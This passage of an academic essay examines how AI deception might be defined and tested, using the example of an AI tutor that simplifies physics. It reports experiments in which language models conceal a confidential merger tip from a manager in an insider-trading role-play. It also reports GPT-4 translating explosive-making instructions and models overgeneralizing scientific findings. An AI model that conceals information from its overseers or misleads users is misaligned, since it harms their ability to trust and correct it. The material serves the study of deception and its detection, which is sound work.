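The conditions are only "semi-ideal" because they don't require people to reason well or draw the right conclusions, so it is possible, at least roughly, to put real people in them and see what they believe. Tarsney leaves out the speaker's mental states partly because they are hard to identify, but mainly because a system that can persuade people to buy harmful products is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head".

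Whether the tutor's lesson is deceptive depends on the question being considered. On how fast the passenger moves, the lesson takes a beginner from uncertainty to 63 miles per hour, an answer an informed learner would endorse. On whether speeds add exactly at all speeds, it might raise the beginner's credence from 0.5 to nearly 1, while an informed learner's would be near 0. The lesson is therefore deceptive about the second question but not the first, whatever the tutor intended. Judging each question separately seems more accurate than giving a single verdict on the whole lesson, and it doesn't let Sam make up for lying about the garage.

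But Tarsney's definition of "endorse" may excuse the tutor altogether. Someone endorses a belief if, from the better-informed position, they regard it as rational or otherwise appropriate *in their actual circumstances*. A learner who later studied relativity might think that believing the simple rule without limits was appropriate for a beginner. If usefulness can make a belief appropriate, the lesson isn't deceptive even about the second question, but neither is a comforting lie that the listener would later be glad to have believed. The excuse probably fails if only evidence can make a belief appropriate, since a beginner's only evidence about fast-moving bodies is the tutor's word.

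Tarsney admits that testing even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work. He suggests that other AI systems could instead add context to misleading statements. For example, such a system could note that the tutor's rule fails near the speed of light.

### Errors that would change a decision

*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, rejects definitions based on intent because auditors can't determine intent from a transcript alone. It counts a misrepresentation as deceptive if it is *material*, meaning that correcting it would plausibly make a real difference to the user's understanding, reliance or decisions in the system's declared use.

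In a course about trains, the rule isn't a material misrepresentation, because telling a capable learner that it overstates the passenger's speed by less than a trillionth of a metre per second would change nothing important. It would be a material misrepresentation in a course that goes on to cover spaceships. The declared use determines which questions count, whereas the response test let the modeler choose them. But a learner who would give up on hearing that the rule is inexact would be greatly affected by the correction. By this standard, as under the three-condition definition, the tutor deceives the learner who most needs the simplification.

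*AgentDecept* (2026), a test for AI agents that use software tools, avoids this with a much narrower definition, which counts only reports that materially mislead users about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome. The statement "I have now taught you everything about how speeds combine" might count, but a false rule of physics does not.

Berger objects that purely behavioural definitions, including Tarsney's and Dung's, cover too many simple and fairly harmless cases and so fail to pick out strategic deception, the kind that could cause large-scale harm. He also thinks they give researchers little guidance on what to look for when searching for deception inside a model. His own definition requires the deceiver's behaviour to result from states that work like a belief that the claim is false and a desire for the listener to accept it. Even a thermostat can have very simple states of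 this kind, so he hopes that attributing them to language models will be less controversial. His definition classifies the tutor the same way as Dung's.

### Whether the listener would agree

AI developers have to decide how a model should behave when a helpful answer isn't strictly true. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest" and to avoid deceptive actions. Helpfulness and honesty seem to conflict in the speed lesson.

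A consent condition could reconcile them. A false belief would count towards deception only if the listener hadn't agreed to it and wouldn't agree if they understood what the speaker was doing. Sam wouldn't have agreed to be sent to a silent coffeehouse so Jack could talk to Mary. Readers wouldn't agree to a false alarm about baby food to save a second. A learner who asks for "the simple version" has agreed to something like the tutor's lesson.

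A tutor can almost never get consent to a particular false belief, because a learner who is told that the rule fails at high speeds no longer believes that it always holds. Learners can agree in advance to simplifications in general, but if they haven't, the tutor has to work out what they would agree to. The learner who would give up on hearing that the rule is inexact would probably accept the simplification, while a capable learner would probably want the caveat. Requiring consent therefore gives much the same results as the duty to add harmless caveats.

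But consent seems to affect whether a deception is wrong, not whether it occurs. Poker players agree to a game in which others will bluff, so they have no complaint when the program Pluribus bluffs. It still deceives them, as Park and colleagues assume. Consent may therefore help more in deciding which deceptions a tutor may use than in defining deception.

The table below compares how the definitions apply to the tutor, assuming that all the learners come to believe that the simple rule always holds, that the tutor earns a reward only for correct answers, and that a wrong answer is worse for the learner than a blank.

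| What the definition depends on | Train, capable learner | Half the speed of light, capable learner | Train, learner who would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | No | Yes | Yes |
| False belief as a means to an outcome other than the truth | No | No | Only if the belief produces the answer |
| Gain to the speaker, using the three basic conditions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Task regret | No | Yes | No |
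| Belief misalignment, using claims A to C | No | No | No |
| What an informed listener would endorse about the answer | No | Yes | No |
| Material misrepresentation | No | Yes, if the course covers such speeds | Yes |
| Consent | Yes, if the learner would want the caveat | Yes, if the learner would want the caveat | No, if the learner would accept the simplification |

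## Testing intent and training honesty in AI systems

An intent-based definition is useful for AI systems only if someone can find out what a system intends. The causal definition of intent depends on the agent's model of the world, which is hard to examine in a real system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that relies only on behaviour. If guaranteeing an outcome makes the system act differently, it intended that outcome. The set of guaranteed outcomes still has to be minimal, but the observer doesn't need to know the system's utilities.

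### Guaranteeing an outcome

Ward and colleagues first apply the test to CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to reach a coin. One agent learned on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent learned on levels with coins in many places. It changed course for a nearby coin, so it intended to get the coin. An observer might not have been able to tell the two agents apart on the original levels.

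They also tried the test on GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, by adding a sentence to the prompt that guaranteed some outcome. In one case, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

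In another case, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana but carried on if the user mentioned an apple, so it intended the user to mention a banana, not an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first and moved on once it had succeeded, so it intended "monkey" as a means to "banana".

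A third result looks wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the result would mean that GPT-4 translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations for GPT-4's refusal. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it didn't intend to teach bomb-making, just as Louis didn't intend to run over his uncle. Or it may have made that connection from the start, and the added sentence led it to prioritize avoiding harm over being helpful. In that case, they think teaching the user may have been intentional. But a change of priorities would have produced the same refusal whether or not GPT-4 had intended the user to learn anything,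 so the refusal is poor evidence of intent under either explanation.

### When behaviour reveals intent

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test gives the same results as their original definition if:

1. whatever outcomes an observer fixes, the agent chooses a policy with the highest expected utility, and
2. the agent departs from the reference policy only for a policy that is strictly better.

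The first condition rules out agents that change their behaviour for no good reason. The second covers cases where two actions are equally good. If the 100 learners can become competent only through the false belief, guaranteeing that belief makes teaching the simple rule and teaching the full account equally good. A tutor that kept teaching the simple rule out of habit would appear not to intend the belief, even though it originally chose the rule to produce that belief.

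Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 roughly satisfies the first condition because it adapts well to many tasks. The translation case suggests that this isn't always enough. The test also applies very widely. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the room will be warm anyway, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent.

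*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a more cautious test for autonomous systems. The test generates alternative versions of what happened and averages two scores over them, an agency score and an "intention quotient". If the agency score is too low, or the intention quotient falls between two thresholds, the result is inconclusive.

### Four mistaken inferences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and a sampling procedure then picks one. Shkolnikov argues that researchers who see only the resulting text can make four mistakes:

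- *Deferred commitment:* treating a model's later report of a choice or reason as evidence that it had already made that choice or had that reason.
- *Selection misattribution:* treating a false answer as the one the model favoured, when the sampling procedure picked an answer that the model had ranked lower.
- *Utility misattribution:* treating a model that favours a false answer as favouring it because of the advantage of misleading someone.
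- *Emergence misattribution:* treating deceptive behaviour in a new situation as evidence that the model developed the strategy independently.

He tested for each mistake in two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Because their weights are publicly available, he could measure the probabilities of the true and false answers before sampling.

In the first experiment, he told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options, and his software entered "DONE" as the model's reply. Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When he asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had stated a secret choice, the model assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9 per cent. So the models could retain a secret choice stated in the prompt, but they also reported choices they had never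 made.

The models gave explanations that fit whichever choice sampling had produced. A developer therefore can't learn why an AI tutor left out the exact rule just by asking it after the lesson, because the tutor may come up with a reason only when asked.

In the second experiment, the models answered questions about a 20-line equipment log, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Sampling sometimes produced the false answer even when the model favoured the true one. The sampling procedure allowed a false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one answer in five was false. Shkolnikov also let a random selector outside the model choose the answer. It chose the false one about 53 per cent of the time, although the models favoured the true one in most cases.

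### Favouring a falsehood because it misleads

The third mistake matters most for the tutor. A tutor may favour a false rule because learners will believe it, or only because it is short. To separate these reasons, Shkolnikov used a stock-trading story developed by other researchers. The model plays Alpha, an automated trader that receives a confidential tip about a merger from a colleague and buys shares. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asks whether Alpha received any non-public information before the announcement, and answering "no" would conceal the tip.

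In one version, Amy knows only what Alpha reports. In the other, she already knows about the tip, so a false answer can't mislead her about it. A model that favoured "No" for reasons unrelated to misleading her should favour it equally in both. Shkolnikov measured the probability of the concealing answer as a share of the combined probability of the concealing and truthful answers. The table gives the main changes in this share, in percentage points.

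| Change to the story | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Amy doesn't already know, all questions | +33 | +13 |
| Amy doesn't already know, positively worded questions | +59 | +25 |
| Amy doesn't already know, negatively worded questions | +8 | +1 |
| Alpha's stated aim is to maximize returns, and concealment keeps the gains | +12 | +9 |
| Alpha's stated aim is to maximize returns, and concealment loses the gains | +3 | +4 |
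| The prompt supplies the tactic of concealment, not just a motive for it | +48 | +24 |

Amy had no effect on the payoff in the first row's comparison, so the result is evidence that both models favoured concealment partly because it could mislead her. But the effect was much smaller for negatively worded questions, such as whether the merger had been unknown to Alpha until the announcement. The sentence saying that Amy already knew also repeated that Alpha had received the tip early, and this repetition alone might have made the truthful answer more likely. A follow-up experiment on what Amy knew was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether the expected change in her beliefs caused the effect.

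The experiments also didn't establish whether the models concealed the tip for gain. Shkolnikov checked whether they had understood how concealment affected the payoff, and their answers fell below his standard, so he treats the results for Alpha's stated aim as exploratory. If the models had been pursuing that aim, it should have made them less likely to conceal the tip when concealment lost money, but it made them slightly more likely to conceal it.

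The last row concerns where the strategy comes from. Giving Alpha an objective and a reason to hide the tip had much less effect than also telling it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. The gap remained when the models reasoned before answering. It was about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen when Shkolnikov cut off the reasoning before it stated an answer. He hadn't preregistered this experiment. It shows that supplying a motive isn't equivalent to supplying a tactic, but a model given only a motive may still work out a deceptive tactic itself or have learned one in training.

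An AI tutor could likewise have learned from textbooks to simplify. That would explain where its lesson came from, but not whether it now gives the lesson in order to create a false belief. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system, so a tutor that misleads learners because its developers told it to could still be deceitful.

### What a language model believes

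The usual definition of deception also requires that the speaker not believe what it leads the listener to believe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is often unclear what a language model believes. They attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. We can often infer what people and animals believe from their behaviour and goals, but we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

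Some researchers distinguish *conditioned* deception from *complex* deception. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then just play in the garden. The deception is conditioned if the dog has learned only that whining opens doors, and complex if it whines because of what its owner will believe. One test is whether it stops when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, an AI tutor may have learned to answer beginners' questions with simple rules, without anything in the model depending on what the beginner will believe.

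Role-play makes it harder to test whether a model intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues discuss MASK, a set of prompts for measuring whether models lie. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and steady voice, as though it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked models about the MASK prompts, larger and newer models generally called most groups of them unconvincing, although the question itself may have made that answer more likely.

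The stock-trading story has the same problem, because a model may give Alpha's false answer without trying to mislead anyone outside the story. Shkolnikov addressed this by telling the models that Alpha's gains were fictional and that he would score their own performance separately. Changing the rule for the models' own score shifted Gemma's answers by about 6 points and Qwen's by about 11, while changing the rule for Alpha's gains shifted them by about 1 and 3. Both objectives therefore seemed to matter, though he regards this comparison as exploratory too.

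A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think Gemini may have come to believe it. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it abandon a character from MASK.

This affects the claim that the tutor doesn't believe the simple rule. Suppose developers tell a language model that it is a teacher in 1850, and it calculates a spaceship's speed by adding. If it gives the exact answer when told to stop role-playing, it was probably playing a part. If it still uses the simple rule, the prompt may have changed its belief, and it would be teaching a mistake that it believed. Its answers in an ordinary conversation wouldn't show which of these happened during the lesson.

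Smith and colleagues also point out that a model that only converses gives observers little evidence besides its statements. They suggest studying models that take actions, which would help in the case of the tutor. If the tutor taught the simple rule but used the exact one when it wrote a program to plan a spacecraft's route, the program would be better evidence of what the tutor believed than another answer in the chat.

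### How often simplifications go too far

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models leave out limits stated in the research they summarize. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader, such as a result about the patients in one trial turning into a claim about patients in general. One trial found that a diabetes drug improved young people's blood sugar control over 26 weeks compared with a placebo, but a model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

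ChatGPT-4o drew a broader conclusion than the original in 48 per cent of its summaries of medical abstracts. The rate rose to 61 per cent when it was asked not to introduce inaccuracies, though the same request lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 14 to 8 per cent. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised medical articles that experts had also summarised, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. These models are now old, and the experts were writing for other experts, so the figures don't show how current models compare with a typical science teacher.

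A broader sentence doesn't always produce a false belief, because readers may infer the limits themselves. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 432 people rated how widely research conclusions applied, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some conclusions were *generics*, statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" that don't specify how many cases they cover. Laypeople rated generics about 0.3 points higher than psychologists did and 0.5 points higher than biomedical researchers did. An expert who expects readers to infer the limits may therefore leave some of them with a broader belief than intended. But the ratings don't show which readers had false beliefs, since some conclusions may apply widely.

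Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a typical finding. Only 6 per cent of people chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64 per cent preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time, often explaining that it was easiest for non-experts to interpret. This resembles the tutor's reason for teaching the simple rule. But Peters and colleagues say that such answers don't reveal a model's beliefs or intentions, and the explanation may have resulted from the choice rather than caused it.

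Readers often like simplifications that experts find lacking. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with a background in science or technology favoured the AI-simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments, although replacing technical terms with general ones could make it less precise. Patient representatives in *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* preferred AI-simplified medical reports, but both experts rated the human versions more complete. *FactPICO* (2024) found that simpler AI summaries of medical research tended to be less factual. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since *ReLay* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI-written plain-language summaries were at least as readable and informative as human ones.

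None of these results shows that a model simplified in order to mislead. To test for that intent, researchers would have to vary what readers already knew, as Shkolnikov varied what Amy knew. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable claims to careful ones. If raters prefer these claims because they are easier to read, any false beliefs are side effects of the training. But if raters prefer them because the claims mislead them about the strength of the evidence, false beliefs help explain why the model learned to make such claims. The summaries would then be deceptive on the functional view, even if the model never considers its readers' beliefs.

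### A proposed test for a tutoring model

A similar experiment could test whether a tutoring model intends its learners' false beliefs. Researchers would give the model the goal of making a beginner competent at train problems and measure how likely it is to teach the simple rule instead of the full account. They would then change one fact about the learner or the available lessons and measure that likelihood again.

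| New information for the tutor | If it drops the simple rule | If it keeps the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| A true explanation works equally well | It doesn't want the false belief for its own sake | It may want the false belief, or may just be repeating familiar wording |
| The learner is already competent | It was teaching the rule to produce competence | It may have another aim, or may be acting out of habit |
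| The learner already believes that speeds always add, and will continue to | It may have intended the belief as a means, or may now want to correct it | The belief was probably a side effect, unless the tutor is acting out of habit |

The true explanation could be "For trains, just add the speeds", which is as short as the simple rule. A tutor that switches to it evidently doesn't value the false belief for its own sake. But it may still have intended that belief as a means in the original lesson, as Bob would leave his garage alone if he had an easier way to get the money. A tutor that keeps the simple rule isn't necessarily trying to mislead, since it may not believe that the alternative works as well. If it does believe this and still leaves learners with a false belief, it is at least failing to add a caveat that has no downside.

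Telling the tutor that the learner is already competent tests a different intention, the aim of making the learner competent. A tutor that teaches the rule only for that purpose should stop teaching it, whether the rule works by producing a false belief or by avoiding algebra. This version can therefore confirm the tutor's aim but can't show whether the false belief was a means to it.

Guaranteeing the false belief tests this directly, but it risks repeating the mistake in the C-4 case. A tutor that hears about a misconception may switch to the full account to correct it, and that attempt would then count as evidence that the tutor had intended the misconception. Telling the tutor that nothing in the lesson can change the learner's mind would reduce this risk, though the tutor might not believe this.

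Ties are easier to deal with, because researchers can break them by offering the tutor one extra point for giving the full account. If competence comes only through the belief, guaranteeing the belief makes the full account worth 91 and the simple rule 90, so the tutor should switch. If competence and the belief are separate effects, the full account is worth only 41, and the tutor should keep the simple rule. Without the guarantee, the simple rule is better in both cases.

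A useful check would be to test the tutor with the learner described earlier, who knows that the rule fails at high speeds but can't use the exact one, because that learner has no misconception to correct. If a tutor switches when the belief is guaranteed and also sees no point in teaching the rule to this learner, it was probably relying on the belief.

Researchers would also need to ask the tutor whether it had understood the new information, since Shkolnikov couldn't interpret his payoff results without such a check. They should vary the wording and include sentences of similar length about irrelevant facts. They should also avoid telling the tutor that learners succeed only by believing the false rule. A tutor that acted on that statement would show that it was willing to use a false belief as a means. But this wouldn't show what the tutor intends in ordinary lessons, because the prompt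 would have supplied the tactic.

### Training that removes deception

Sahbane and colleagues compare two methods for training systems not to deceive. *Path-specific objectives* remove the arrow that runs from the speaker's decision to the listener's during training, so the speaker gains nothing by influencing the listener. *Shielding* keeps the arrow but checks each new policy for deception before adopting it.

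In the attack-or-defend game, both methods work. Without the arrow, the signaller can't affect whether the target attacks, so it learns the honest policy.

Their second game is closer to teaching. A speaker sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends a message to a listener, who has to bet on the number. The speaker usually gains when the listener bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if the listener bets on the next number, with 0 following 2. The speaker gains most by naming the next number in those cases and telling the truth in the rest. The listener still does best to trust the message, because it is right 90 per cent of the time.

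| Training method | Attack-or-defend game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

In the betting game, the speaker can gain only by influencing the listener. Once training removes that influence, all messages are equally good for the speaker, so it has no reason to send a true one. The listener has to guess and is right a third of the time, whereas under the honest policy it is always right. The same training would leave a tutor whose only aim is the learner's competence with no reason to prefer either the simple rule or the exact one to nonsense.

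Shielding starts with a policy known to be safe. The program searches for a policy that scores higher and checks it against the three conditions for deception in every possible setting. If it finds no deception, the new policy replaces the old one. The speaker can therefore learn to send useful messages as long as they aren't deceptive.

For the 100 learners, however, shielding would repeat the definition's mistake. If the safe policy is to give the full account, the shield would reject the simple rule on train questions as deceptive to the 50 learners who need it, so only 40 learners would become competent instead of 90. Letting the tutor choose a separate lesson for each learner wouldn't help, because the shield would still block the simple rule for those 50.

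If the first condition instead required the tutor to intend the false belief, the shield would allow the simple rule when that belief is a side effect, but not when it is a means. The shield would also reject a lesson for the whole class if the lesson deceived even one learner, because the check rejects any policy that is deceptive in at least one setting. Adding a caveat would solve this only if it kept every learner from being deceived.

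Sahbane and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Their games last only one step, and the listener's policy never changes. Checking every setting may be impossible in realistic problems, so they suggest checking a random sample. For a tutor, that would mean testing a lesson on some of the learners it might teach. The test could miss an unusual learner whom the tutor deceives.
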